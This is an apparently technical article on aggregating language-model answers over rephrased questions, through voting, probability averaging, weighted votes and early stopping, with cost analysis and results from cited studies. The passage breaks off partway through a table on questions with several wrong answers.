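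An odd number of calls prevents ties only when there are two candidates. With three, five calls can split 2–2–1. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, note that a plain vote has no clear way to break a tie except at random. In their experiments, they broke ties by taking the last answer, which makes the result repeatable.

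If probabilities are available, they make a better tie-breaker. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) uses them this way with three different models. If at least two models agree, their answer wins. Otherwise, the system outputs the answer with the highest average probability, although the accompanying text describes the fallback as following the most confident model, which can give a different answer. Without probabilities, the program can ask the model one or two more rephrasings. It can also fall back on the answer to the user's original wording, which needs no extra model calls but makes the output depend on that wording again.

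If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, each call that changes its answer can narrow the gap by at most two. The winner therefore stays ahead after any *m* changes if 2m < n₁ − n₂. In a 7–2 vote, the winner stays ahead after any two changes, but in a 5–4 vote, a single change can reverse the result.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related guarantee for an odd number of models. If more than half of them keep giving the same answer under every change to the input within set limits, their majority vote does too. This condition is hard to meet, and the shared answer may be false.

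For averages, the same work relies on the joint convexity of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Because of this property, when a rewording shifts each of the *k* distributions, their average shifts by no more than the mean of the individual shifts. But if X and Y have nearly equal average probabilities, even a small shift can change which one ranks first.

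When logarithms are averaged instead of probabilities, a single probability close to zero can rule out an answer. If two rephrasings give X a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.001, averaging the probabilities still selects X, with 0.60, but averaging the logarithms selects Y, with 0.70. This is a bad outcome if the third rephrasing is faulty. Setting a minimum probability limits the damage, and a minimum of 0.02 would put X ahead again. The program needs a minimum anyway when a model reports only its most likely tokens, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

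Some evidence favours averaging logarithms. *When to Ensemble* (2025), which combines different models, reports that this generally performed well, and attributes the result to its concentrating probability on the token the models most agree on. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested pairs of prompts on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared probability averaging with the product of the probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging logarithms, and with two rules that use only the lowest or the highest probability an answer gets. The product and the lowest-probability rule generally did better than probability averaging, and combining prompts usually beat the better single prompt. The exception was the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the closest of their five tasks to answering a factual question.

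This result depends heavily on the accuracy measure, which is the probability that an answer drawn at random from the combined distribution is correct. On that measure, an equally weighted average of two prompts' answer distributions scores exactly the mean of their two scores, so it can never beat the better prompt.

That ceiling does not apply to a system that always outputs the most likely answer. Suppose one wording gives the correct answers to two yes/no questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Each wording gets one question right, but averaging gives both correct answers a probability of 0.65, so the system gets both right. With only two wordings and two candidate answers, averaging the probabilities always selects the same answer as averaging their logarithms.

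### When one confident phrasing should prevail

In the X/Y example, the averages select Y mostly because the first two rephrasings barely favour X, giving it probabilities of 0.55 and 0.52. The third could be much less confident in Y and still change the result, because probability averaging selects Y whenever the third gives X a probability below 0.43.

The best reason for preferring Y is that a vote counts an answer with probability 0.52 as heavily as one with probability 0.99, although the first is close to a coin toss. The three rephrasings contribute log odds, log(P(X)/P(Y)), of 0.20, 0.08 and −2.94. If these probabilities are reliable and the rephrasings supply separate evidence, Y is clearly the better answer.

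Both conditions are doubtful when one model answers all the rephrasings. The model may be confident because a rephrasing dropped a condition or hinted at an answer, and one bad format can similarly lower an average. A rephrasing that preserves the question's meaning can also mislead the model. In the Brazilian example, the third wording passed every check for meaning, but the model gave the wrong city a probability of 0.80.

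If one rephrasing strongly favours a different answer from the others, that is a good reason to check whether its meaning has changed. If it has, the program should drop that rephrasing, whichever answer it favours. If not, the program can write a few more rephrasings with a similar structure. If these also strongly favour the outlier's answer, the result does not depend on one odd sentence, and there is a better case for counting it. If they give that answer a probability near 0.5, the vote is close to a toss-up and the outlier is probably a quirk.

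A builder can choose between voting and averaging by testing both on questions with known answers. Only the questions on which the two methods disagree affect the choice. Suppose they disagree on 50 out of 1,000 questions, and averaging is right on 30 of these, voting on 12 and neither on 8. Averaging is then ahead by 18 questions, or 1.8 percentage points. The test has to use the same model and the same method of rephrasing as the finished system, because changing either could change how reliable a confident answer is.

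### Averaging at every token

The rules so far combine finished answers. Guo, Zhao and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Rephrasing to Remember*, combine the predictions while the model is writing:

1. The model writes up to two rephrasings of the question.
2. The program puts the original and each rephrasing in a separate prompt, and obtains the probabilities of the next token after each one.
3. It averages these probabilities and selects the token with the highest average.
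4. It adds that token to the end of every prompt, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answer is complete.

All the prompts produce one shared answer, so there is nothing to match afterwards. But the "USA" problem can recur with tokens. If the average probabilities for the first token are 0.3 for "USA", 0.3 for "United" and 0.4 for "Canada", the program writes "Canada", although the United States has 0.6 in total. The method also requires the next-token probabilities at every step and control over which token comes next, which usually means running the model oneself.

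Combining token by token can also give a different result from combining whole answers. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small, old model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities to find continuations that suited both. Multiplying at each token put too much weight on bland continuations such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers put more weight on "Carl Sagan". Over 200 continuations, the whole-answer scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those from a single prompt asking for a favourite physicist and author, compared with 0.09 for the token-by-token scores.

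Guo and colleagues tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 200 questions each from MyriadLAMA and HotpotQA. MyriadLAMA tests recall of single facts, and HotpotQA questions require combining several. The table gives accuracy when five solved examples preceded each question.

| Model size | MyriadLAMA, original question | MyriadLAMA, combined | HotpotQA, original question | HotpotQA, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
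| 0.6B | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.130 |
| 1.7B | 0.365 | 0.310 | 0.110 | 0.220 |
| 4B | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.160 | 0.280 |
| 8B | 0.390 | 0.385 | 0.230 | 0.345 |
| 14B | 0.365 | 0.460 | 0.335 | 0.395 |

On MyriadLAMA, the largest model gained 19 questions out of 200 and the smallest lost 29. The changes at 4B and 8B were three questions gained and one lost, which could easily be due to chance. Guo and colleagues found in the intermediate outputs that the smaller models often wrote meaningless rephrasings or repeated the solved examples. The high sampling temperature of 1.5 may have made this worse.

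Combining answers helped every model on HotpotQA, with or without solved examples. Without examples, it raised the 8B model's score from 0.055 to 0.185. Adding five solved examples to the original question, without combining answers, raised the score to 0.230. Scoring required an exact match after normalising the strings, so some of the answers marked wrong without examples were probably correct facts in the wrong form. Part of the gain from combining may therefore come from better-formed answers rather than better recall.

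They then studied the rephrasings themselves, using the 100 that MyriadLAMA supplies for each fact. For each of 200 questions they drew five sets of five rephrasings. They counted how many rephrasings in a set the model answered correctly on their own, and compared this with the accuracy of the combined answer on four of the models:

| Rephrasings answered correctly alone | Accuracy of the combined answer |
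|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 4–5% |
| 1 of 5 | 21–36% |
| 2 of 5 | 54–67% |
| 3 of 5 | 80–95% |
| 4 of 5 | 91–99% |
| 5 of 5 | 99–100% |

Guo and colleagues call this count the quality of the set and conclude that quality matters most. But the count estimates the correct share, and the model can answer even a good rephrasing incorrectly. Sets with more correct answers should be expected to give better combined answers, and a deployed system can't select its rephrasings this way without already knowing the answer.

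Guo and colleagues found that averaging gave the right answer more than half the time when only two of the five rephrasings did. A vote would also succeed in some of these cases, when the three wrong answers all differ. The researchers did not run a vote on the same sets, so the experiment does not establish that averaging is better than voting.

They also varied the number and diversity of the rephrasings. Going from one to eight rephrasings helped at first and then made little difference. They ranked sets of rephrasings by how much the wording varied in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, measuring differences in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. Accuracy rose with diversity on all three measures but levelled off or fluctuated among the most diverse sets. For meaning, this may be because some of the most distant rephrasings were no longer quite the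 same question.

The paper appeared without peer review, and it is unclear which rule it tests. Its method section describes averaging probabilities, but its abstract describes averaging logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Averaging logits is equivalent to averaging logarithms, and would give Y 0.71 instead of 0.63 in the X/Y example. Anyone reproducing the method should try both.

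### Having the model choose among free-text answers

Exact matching fails on long answers because two good explanations of the same thing rarely use the same words. Grouping by meaning still works if each answer contains one short fact. For other answers, the system can show the model all the candidates and ask it to choose.

In 2023, Raj and colleagues tested a method called Ask-to-Choose. They listed the candidate answers in a prompt as numbered options, followed by "Don't know the correct answer", and asked the model to pick the most correct one. They used paraphrases of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and measured how often one answer implied another.

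This score rose from 35.5 to 84.4 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and from 26.5 to 66.3 for Google's Flan-T5 XL, both trained to follow instructions. It fell from 24.9 to 10.3 for StableVicuna-13B and from 13.6 to 9.8 for Llama 2 13B. On a question about the spiciest part of a chilli pepper, Llama 2 wrote about the chemicals in peppers and never picked an option.

The answers also became more consistent without becoming much more accurate. For text-davinci-003, one measure of similarity to the reference answers fell from 42.1 to 41.0, and another rose from 43.9 to 45.5.

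Two years later, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) described a fuller version in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*. The model answers each paraphrase and shortens each answer to one or two words. A program then removes duplicates, and the model chooses from the remaining answers. On 817 TruthfulQA questions, each worded five ways, the score rose for all nine models they tested, from 48.2 to 90.0 for GPT-4 and from 21.8 to 47.8 for Llama 2 7B.

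These figures probably overstate what a deployed system would gain. The "before" answers were free text, while the "after" answers were short options from a shared list, which makes agreement much easier. The method as described also includes the original question's known answer among the options, which a deployed system would not have. Raj and colleagues mention majority voting as an alternative with different trade-offs but do not compare the two.

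Some models are strongly biased toward options in a particular position, so a builder who uses this method should shuffle the options. Removing duplicates also hides how many calls returned each answer. If four calls returned Rio and one returned Salvador, the model is given the two as equal options. It makes sense to group the answers first, accept a clear majority, and ask the model to choose only when the groups are close in size or the answers are hard to group.

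### Weighted votes

Wang and colleagues found that weighting each vote by the model's own confidence in the answer, the obvious choice of weight, made practically no difference on arithmetic problems.

**Weights from past accuracy.** Arora and colleagues made an early attempt to weight prompts by how accurate they are and how much their errors overlap. They began with five prompts for each of two tasks in which the model judged whether a statement followed from a passage. The majority vote scored 2.2 points above the average prompt on one task and 2 points below it on the other. The prompts differed considerably in accuracy and tended to fail on the same examples, and a plain vote doesn't account for either problem.

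Their solution was weak supervision, a family of methods that estimate each prompt's accuracy from patterns of agreement, without an answer key. A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose three prompts answer many yes/no questions, make independent errors, and are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. If prompts *i* and *j* have accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ and agree on a fraction Aᵢⱼ of the questions, then

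2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1) × (2pⱼ − 1).

Three pairs of prompts give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If the first and second prompts agree on 74 percent of questions, the first and third on 58 percent, and the second and third on 56 percent, the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 (assuming each prompt beats chance). The best weight for an independent voter is log(p/(1 − p)), so the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. The first prompt therefore outvotes the other two combined, which its higher accuracy justifies.

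This formula would overrate prompts that share errors, because they agree more often than it allows for. Arora and colleagues therefore also estimated the dependencies between prompts. Across 20 benchmarks, their weighting beat the majority vote by up to 8.7 points. Their full method, which also turns each task into open-ended questions, helped most when the supplied text contained the answer and less when the model had to recall facts from memory.

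This kind of weighting suits fixed templates and format variants, which a system uses on thousands of questions. A rephrasing written for one user's question has no past results for estimating its accuracy. A system could still track the accuracy of styles of rephrasing, such as formal or compressed, if each style performs similarly across questions.

**Weights from inside the model.** Jiang and colleagues use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing each response. They score an answer as

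λ × similarity + (1 − λ) × vote share,

where similarity is the average similarity between the activations of the responses that gave this answer, and λ sets the balance. The idea is that responses which reach the same answer through very different internal states are less trustworthy. With λ at 0.5 and a vote of seven to five, the smaller group wins if its similarity is more than 0.17 higher.

The tests covered four open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with 6 or 12 responses per question. On questions where the responses disagreed, a plain vote was right 44.7 to 52.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. Weighting the votes added 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. The gain across all questions must be smaller, because weighting can't change a unanimous answer. If a third of the questions had split answers, a 1.8-point gain on those questions would be a 0.6-point gain overall.

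Jiang and colleagues tuned λ and the choice of network layer on half of the data, so a builder would need questions with known answers to tune them the same way. Their prompts also varied only the instruction to explain the reasoning, so the result may not carry over to rephrased questions. A version that doesn't need access to activations uses a separate model to judge from the text whether the responses imply one another. It gained 0.6 to 1.1 points, which is most of the benefit for some models. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when a model is confidently and systematically wrong.

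In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) look for a critical token, a point in the model's reasoning where a different word could change the outcome. They try up to ten alternatives there and continue the reasoning from each one under the original question and under three or four paraphrases. They choose the alternative whose answer to the original question matches the most answers to the paraphrases. To break ties, they weight each paraphrase in proportion to exp(−2s), where *s* is its similarity to the original question, so a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.75 counts about 1.5 times as much as one with 0.95.

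With Llama-3.1-8B, this selection rule beat a majority vote by 0.8 to 2.4 points on five benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the benchmark closest to factual questions, the rule scored 88.3 percent and the vote 86.2 percent. But the vote used only continuations of the original question, so the two methods differed in their prompts as well as their rules. A plain vote over paraphrases, without replacing any critical tokens, scored 61.6 percent on ARC-Challenge. The method's advantage there seems to come mostly from replacing tokens, and very little from how it counts the answers.

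Giving more weight to unusual paraphrases is also risky. Shi and colleagues' published paraphrasing prompt includes a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. Three of its five sample paraphrases change the amount of white, for example to one and a half times the blue. A paraphrase that changes the problem in this way may well be less similar to the original, and the tie-breaking rule would then give it extra weight.

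## How much accuracy the extra calls buy

In a vote over rephrasings, the model answers several times instead of once and reads a different wording each time. Either change could explain an improvement over a single call. One way to tell is to compare the vote with self-consistency, which samples the same number of answers to a single wording. A builder should also compare the vote with one call to a stronger model, since that could be bought with the same money.

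Writing the rephrasings also takes one model call, so a vote over four rephrasings uses five calls and should be compared with five self-consistency samples. If the original question also gets a vote, the comparison should use six samples.

### Rephrasing compared with resampling

Kozodoi and colleagues tested all of these options, mainly on Claude 4.5 Haiku. They drew 400 questions from each of six benchmarks:

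- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects
- MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into 14 languages
- MMMU, questions that include images
- HLE, very hard questions written by experts
- Math500, mathematics problems
- IMDB Reviews, film reviews to label as positive or negative

In every call, the model reasoned for up to 200 words before answering. The sampling temperature was 0.75, so the rephrased calls varied in their sampling as well as their wording. The researchers also tried deliberate misspellings, with a 5 percent chance of altering each word. They used a separate set of questions to choose between two, four and six variants for each method and benchmark.

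| Method | Average gain over a single call (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasings | 1.79 | 0.88 to 2.71 |
| Misspellings | 1.25 | 0.25 to 2.21 |
| Self-consistency | 0.92 | 0.04 to 1.79 |

Rephrasing added about 43 correct answers over 2,400 questions and self-consistency added about 22, so roughly half of rephrasing's benefit came from asking more than once. Rephrasing beat self-consistency on five of the six benchmarks, and the difference between their average gains was statistically significant.

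Kozodoi and colleagues present rephrasing as needing fewer calls, since the chosen settings averaged 4.33 rephrasings and 4.67 self-consistency samples. But counting the call that writes the rephrasings raises the first average to 5.33, so rephrasing used more calls. On MMMLU, rephrasing led by 1.50 points, using six variants against two samples. On Math500, it led by 1.52 points with four variants against six samples, so a larger budget can't explain that lead. However, when the researchers tried up to ten calls on Math500, rephrasing peaked at five, while self-consistency kept improving and had nearly caught up by ten.

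Each of those leads is only about six questions. When Haiku answered its own rephrasings, its MMMLU score was 82.50 percent in one of the paper's tables and 81.70 percent in another, presumably from separate runs. The pooled result is more trustworthy than any single benchmark's result.

Voting makes no difference when every call gives the same answer. This table shows the percentage of questions on which the answers differed, with four variants per question. It omits IMDB, where there was almost no disagreement.

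| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Rephrasings | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 38.0 |
| MMLU | 10.1 | 13.5 | 19.8 |
| MMMLU | 19.7 | 24.6 | 38.4 |
| MMMU | 31.9 | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| HLE | 61.6 | 70.0 | 70.9 |
| All five | 22.8 | 27.4 | 37.8 |

On MMLU, rephrasing produced differing answers on only about one question in seven, so the vote could affect only those questions. Misspellings caused the most disagreement but improved accuracy less. Math500 suggests a possible reason, since swapping or deleting a character in a formula can turn it into a different problem, so many of the additional answers were probably wrong. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps only when the variants keep the meaning. That is plausible, although the 0.54-point difference between rephrasings and misspellings is small compared with the width of the intervals.

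The tariffs question from the same paper shows how rewording differs from resampling. Self-consistency sampled answers to the same vague wording and gave the wrong answer with both four and six samples, whereas two of the four rephrasings led the model to the correct answer.

*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports no significant gain in accuracy from increasing the number of calls from one to seven. The study used three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash to score material against set criteria. Repeated calls to the same model agreed almost perfectly, with kappa between 0.886 and 0.969.

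None of the benchmarks that Kozodoi and colleagues used tests recall alone. MMLU comes closest, but it lists the possible answers, and many of its questions require reasoning. The experiment also covers only one family of Anthropic models, and the company has since released newer ones.

The results on open factual questions are less encouraging. Faghih and colleagues compared the majority grade across rephrasings with the grade for the original wording. On SimpleQA, the majority grade was correct more often for one of 13 models, by 0.1 points. It was correct equally often for two models and less often for ten. GPT-4o had the largest loss, 3.4 points.

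A vote over the answers themselves would do at least as well as these figures, ties aside. If correct responses outnumber all the incorrect ones together, they also outnumber any particular wrong answer. But the right answer can also win a vote without a majority. Suppose four calls give the right answer, three give one wrong answer and two give another. The majority grade is "incorrect", five to four, but the right answer wins the vote with four. The SimpleQA figures are therefore lower bounds, and they do not show whether a vote over the answers would have beaten the single call.

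### Why small and large models gain differently

On MMMLU, Kozodoi and colleagues repeated the comparison with two larger models from the same family. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Single call | Self-consistency | Rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 79.75 | 81.00 | 82.50 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.50 | 86.75 | 87.50 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 88.25 | 88.25 | 88.50 |

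Combining answers to rephrasings raised accuracy by 2.75 points for Haiku (eleven questions), 2.00 for Sonnet (eight) and 0.25 for Opus (one). Haiku with rephrasings was still three points below a single call to Sonnet, and Sonnet with rephrasings was slightly below a single call to Opus. The researchers accept that voting is no substitute for a stronger model when one is affordable.

Kamoda and colleagues saw gains mainly in smaller models, while Guo and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models gained more. One possible explanation is that very weak models write bad rephrasings and very strong ones have little left to gain, so models in between benefit most.

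We can test the first half of this by giving every model the same rephrasings. Faghih and colleagues did so on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, with rephrasings that GPT-4.1-mini wrote and checked. They then repeated the analysis using only the rephrasings that GPT-5 also approved. The table shows how many points the majority vote gained or lost compared with the original wording.

| Qwen3 model | Checked by GPT-4.1-mini | Also checked by GPT-5 |
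|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | +2.28 |
| 1.7B | −0.30 | +1.13 |
| 4B | +0.81 | +1.03 |
| 8B | −1.01 | −0.62 |
| 14B | −1.22 | −0.72 |
| 32B | −1.82 | −1.13 |

With shared rephrasings and the stricter check, the smallest model gained the most and the largest lost the most. This supports Guo and colleagues' view that their smallest models lost accuracy on MyriadLAMA because those models wrote poor rephrasings. The stricter check also improved the result at every size. Across all 15 models in this test, the average went from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.4.

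The order was less regular with GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, although the 0.6B model still gained the most of the six. A small change to the wording of these arithmetic problems can alter the answer, so the check may matter less for short factual questions.

Once the model writing the rephrasings is capable enough, using a stronger one seems to make no difference to accuracy. Kozodoi and colleagues found that Haiku averaged 71.51 percent over the six benchmarks when it wrote its own rephrasings, 71.46 percent when Sonnet wrote them, and 71.12 percent when Opus did. Sonnet and Opus cost three to five times as much as Haiku per rephrasing call.

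If a model is below that level, a larger one can write the rephrasings. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, for small models that could not reliably rephrase a long prompt in one go. The program splits the prompt into sentences, has the model rephrase each one, and combines the results. Three sentences with three versions each give 27 prompts. It also forces the output into a fixed format so that the model returns the right number of rephrasings. Splitting doesn't help with a one-sentence question, but the fixed format still does.

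The second half of the explanation is only partly right. Opus got 47 of the 400 MMMLU questions wrong in a single call, so it had plenty of room to improve, but rephrasing reduced its errors by only one. Rephrasing cut Haiku's errors from 81 to 70 and Sonnet's from 58 to 50, about 14 percent each. Perhaps Opus gets most of its remaining errors wrong under every wording, so voting can't correct them. With so few questions, chance could also account for much of the difference.

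The HLE results are even clearer evidence that a high error rate doesn't guarantee a large gain from voting. Haiku got about 97 percent of those questions wrong in a single call, and voting raised its accuracy only to about 4 percent. A vote can correct an answer only when the right answer is the most common one across the other wordings.

Kozodoi and colleagues recommend the method mainly when a single call is right 40 to 80 percent of the time. Haiku's single-call accuracy falls in that range on only two of their six benchmarks, MMMU and MMMLU, where the method added 2.0 and 2.75 points. The advice makes sense, but little evidence supports it.

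Kamoda and colleagues' results fit this account less well. Every model got the same variants, so the models' own skill at rephrasing did not affect the results. The researchers do not explain why the gains were uneven.

### What the calls cost

Providers of hosted models usually charge separately for input and output tokens, and output tokens cost more. Let *x* and *y* be the prices of one input and one output token. If the rephrasing call uses *R* input and *S* output tokens, and each of *n* answer calls uses *A* input and *B* output tokens, the cost per question is

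(Rx + Sy) + n × (Ax + By).

For example, a small model might cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. These round figures stand in for the provider's current list prices. The rephrasing prompt has 250 tokens, and the model returns four rephrasings of 25 tokens each, which costs $0.75 per thousand questions. The model then answers the original question and each of the four rephrasings.

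If the model answers directly, an answer call might use 50 input and 10 output tokens. If it reasons first, the call might use 250 input and 300 output tokens. The table gives the cost per thousand questions, including the cost of single calls to models priced three and five times as high per token.

| Procedure | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | $0.10 | $1.75 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | $0.50 | $8.75 |
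| Original and four rephrasings | $1.25 | $9.50 |
| Single call, model at three times the price | $0.30 | $5.25 |
| Single call, model at five times the price | $0.50 | $8.75 |

The rephrasing call adds little to the total cost when the model reasons at length, but when the model answers a short factual question directly, the rephrasing call costs more than all five answers together. The whole vote then costs 12.5 times as much as a single answer. Fixed templates and rotated answer options avoid the rephrasing call.

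Kozodoi and colleagues calculate that rephrasing gained about 1.5 times as much accuracy per dollar as self-consistency. Switching to a stronger model seems to be much better value than either. On MMMLU, changing from Haiku to Sonnet added 57.5 correct answers per thousand questions. If Sonnet costs three times as much per token and writes answers of the same length, the extra cost is $3.50 at the table's prices, or about 6 cents per additional correct answer. Using six rephrasings with Haiku added 27.5 correct answers. This takes six answer calls and a slightly longer rephrasing call, so the extra cost is about $9.75, or 35 cents per additional correct answer.

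Voting over rephrasings makes the most financial sense for a builder who cannot switch to a stronger model, for instance because the system has to run on the owner's hardware. A builder who already uses the best available model cannot switch either, but may gain very little from voting.

The extra calls need not multiply the waiting time, because the program can run the answer calls in parallel. *Follow the Path* (2025) mentions several ways to do this, including multiple processors, batches and simultaneous requests to a hosted model. The rephrasing call still has to finish before the model can answer the rephrasings. The total wait is then about

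time for the rephrasing call + time for the slowest answer call.

The slowest of several calls tends to be slower than a typical one. If each call has a 5 percent chance of taking more than four seconds, the chance that at least one of five will is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A program can limit the delay by setting a deadline and counting the votes that have arrived by then. It can also send the original question while the model is writing the rephrasings, so that at least one answer is ready early.

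### Stopping once the vote is decided

With five planned calls, a 3–0 lead settles the result, because the last two calls cannot overturn it. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes, the runner-up has n₂ and *r* calls remain, the program can stop as soon as

n₁ − n₂ > r.

The program can stop once one answer has three of the five votes, because the remaining calls can't change the winner. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026), which deals with adaptive sensing rather than language models, calls this curtailment. If each call independently gives the model's usual answer with probability 0.9 and the same rival answer otherwise, the average number of answer calls falls from five to about 3.3. The program does lose the exact vote share, since a 3–0 lead could have ended as 3–2 or 5–0.

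Larger budgets allow bigger savings if the builder accepts a small risk of changing the result. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the best-known rule of this kind, Adaptive-Consistency, in 2023. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains that the rule compares only the two leading answers. The leader's true share, θ, is initially assumed to be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. After v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. The program stops when the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 passes a chosen threshold.

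| Votes | Probability that the leader stays ahead |
|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.94 |
| 4–0 | 0.97 |
| 5–1 | 0.94 |
| 6–1 | 0.96 |

With a threshold of 0.95, sampling can stop after four matching answers, but a single different answer raises the minimum to seven calls. This rule saves no calls in a vote of five, where curtailment already stops at 3–0. With the 40 samples that Wang and colleagues used, the rule can stop after four calls, whereas curtailment needs at least 21.

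The rule assumes that every vote is a random draw from the same distribution. That is reasonable for samples of one prompt. For rephrasings, the program should shuffle the wordings before sending them to the model. Otherwise the first few may all be close to the original, and agreement among their answers would be weak evidence of what the remaining wordings would produce.

Later methods use information beyond the vote counts. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) combines the model's confidence in each response into a probability for each candidate answer, and stops when one answer's probability is high enough. Over five reasoning benchmarks, this cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 points of ordinary self-consistency. A difference of 0.4 points is not negligible, because it is nearly half of what self-consistency gained for Haiku.

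*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes several alternatives. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which is easy to implement, stops making calls when all the answers in a recent window agree. BlendASC shares one budget across a set of questions and gives more calls to those on which the model is less certain, so it is better suited to processing a large batch overnight than to answering users who are waiting.

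Stopping early also conflicts with running calls in parallel. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) notes that methods such as Adaptive-Consistency generate responses one after another, so a program that saves money this way may make the user wait longer. A reasonable compromise is to send three calls at once and two more only if the first three disagree. This never takes more than two rounds, and it averages about 3.5 calls in the example with probability 0.9.

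Neither approach recovers the cost of writing the rephrasings. In the direct-answer example, stopping after three answers instead of five saves $0.20 out of $1.25. To save more, the system has to decide in advance whether to vote at all. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) similarly points out that going from five samples to two reduces the cost by a factor of at most 2.5, whereas skipping self-consistency saves the full cost.

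Answering the original question first and writing rephrasings only if the model seems unsure would miss some of the cases that matter most. For example, if a user asks about Brazil's former capital in the third wording, the model gives Salvador a probability of 0.80, and the system may well accept that answer without checking any other wording.

### Putting the rephrasings in one call

A model can also use rephrasings without voting. In Rephrase and Respond, a 2023 method by Deng and colleagues, the model rephrases the question once to clarify it, then answers.

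Faghih and colleagues tested a prompt that instructs the model to paraphrase the question several times, use the original and the paraphrases to understand what the user wants, and give one final answer or say that it doesn't know. In preliminary tests, writing the paraphrases in a separate call made no meaningful difference.

They report that performance improved for six of the seven models they ran on part of SimpleQA. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers before and after the change. The last column, calculated from these figures, is the percentage of attempted answers that were correct.

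| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 45 → 49 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 9 → 10 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 21 → 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 5 → 5 |

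Six models gave more correct answers, but they also gave more wrong ones because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5-turbo gave about nine additional wrong answers for every additional correct one, which makes it a worse system for most users. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with correct answers rising by 2.4 points and wrong answers by only 0.2. GPT-4o, the only model whose score fell, declined more questions and was right more often when it did answer.

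Faghih and colleagues attribute the gains to knowledge that the original wording did not bring out. However, much of the change could be more guessing, because the instruction to give a single final answer may have led the models to attempt questions they would otherwise have declined. A better control would give the model the same instructions and the original question, but no paraphrases.

At the example prices, with 150 input and 110 output tokens, this kind of prompt costs about $0.70 per thousand questions, compared with $1.25 for the vote and $0.10 for a direct answer. But it returns only one answer, so there is no vote share to show whether different wordings would have led to different answers.

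## When most phrasings lead to the same wrong answer

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win. This raises accuracy when that answer is right and lowers accuracy when the answer is wrong.

### What five votes can correct

Take a question with two possible answers, and let *p* be its correct share. If the program draws five rephrasings independently, the vote is right when the model answers at least three of them correctly. The probability of this is

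10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The terms are the probabilities of three, four and five correct answers, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which calls are correct. When *p* is 0.6, the terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. The sum is 0.99 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.16 when *p* is 0.3.

Suppose a system receives 100 such questions. The first column below gives the share of phrasings that lead to the right answer. The other columns give the expected number of right answers, assuming the user's own wording is a random draw from the possible rephrasings.

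| Correct share | Questions | Single call | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45.00 | 49.57 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 15.00 | 17.06 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 7.50 | 4.08 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 67.50 | 70.71 | 75 |

Voting over five phrasings gains 6.6 correct answers in the first two groups and loses 3.4 in the third, so accuracy rises from 67.5 to 70.7 percent. The shares are invented, but similar offsetting losses may be one reason measured average gains are small.

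More votes can't raise this system's accuracy above 75 percent, because only 75 of the questions have a correct share above one half. Accuracy also approaches that limit slowly. For a question with a correct share of 0.6, it takes about 40 votes for the majority to be right nine times out of ten.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one only needs to be the most frequent. The next table shows three questions with the same correct share of 0.4 but different wrong answers. The program breaks ties at random.

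| Shares of the wrong answers | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0 |
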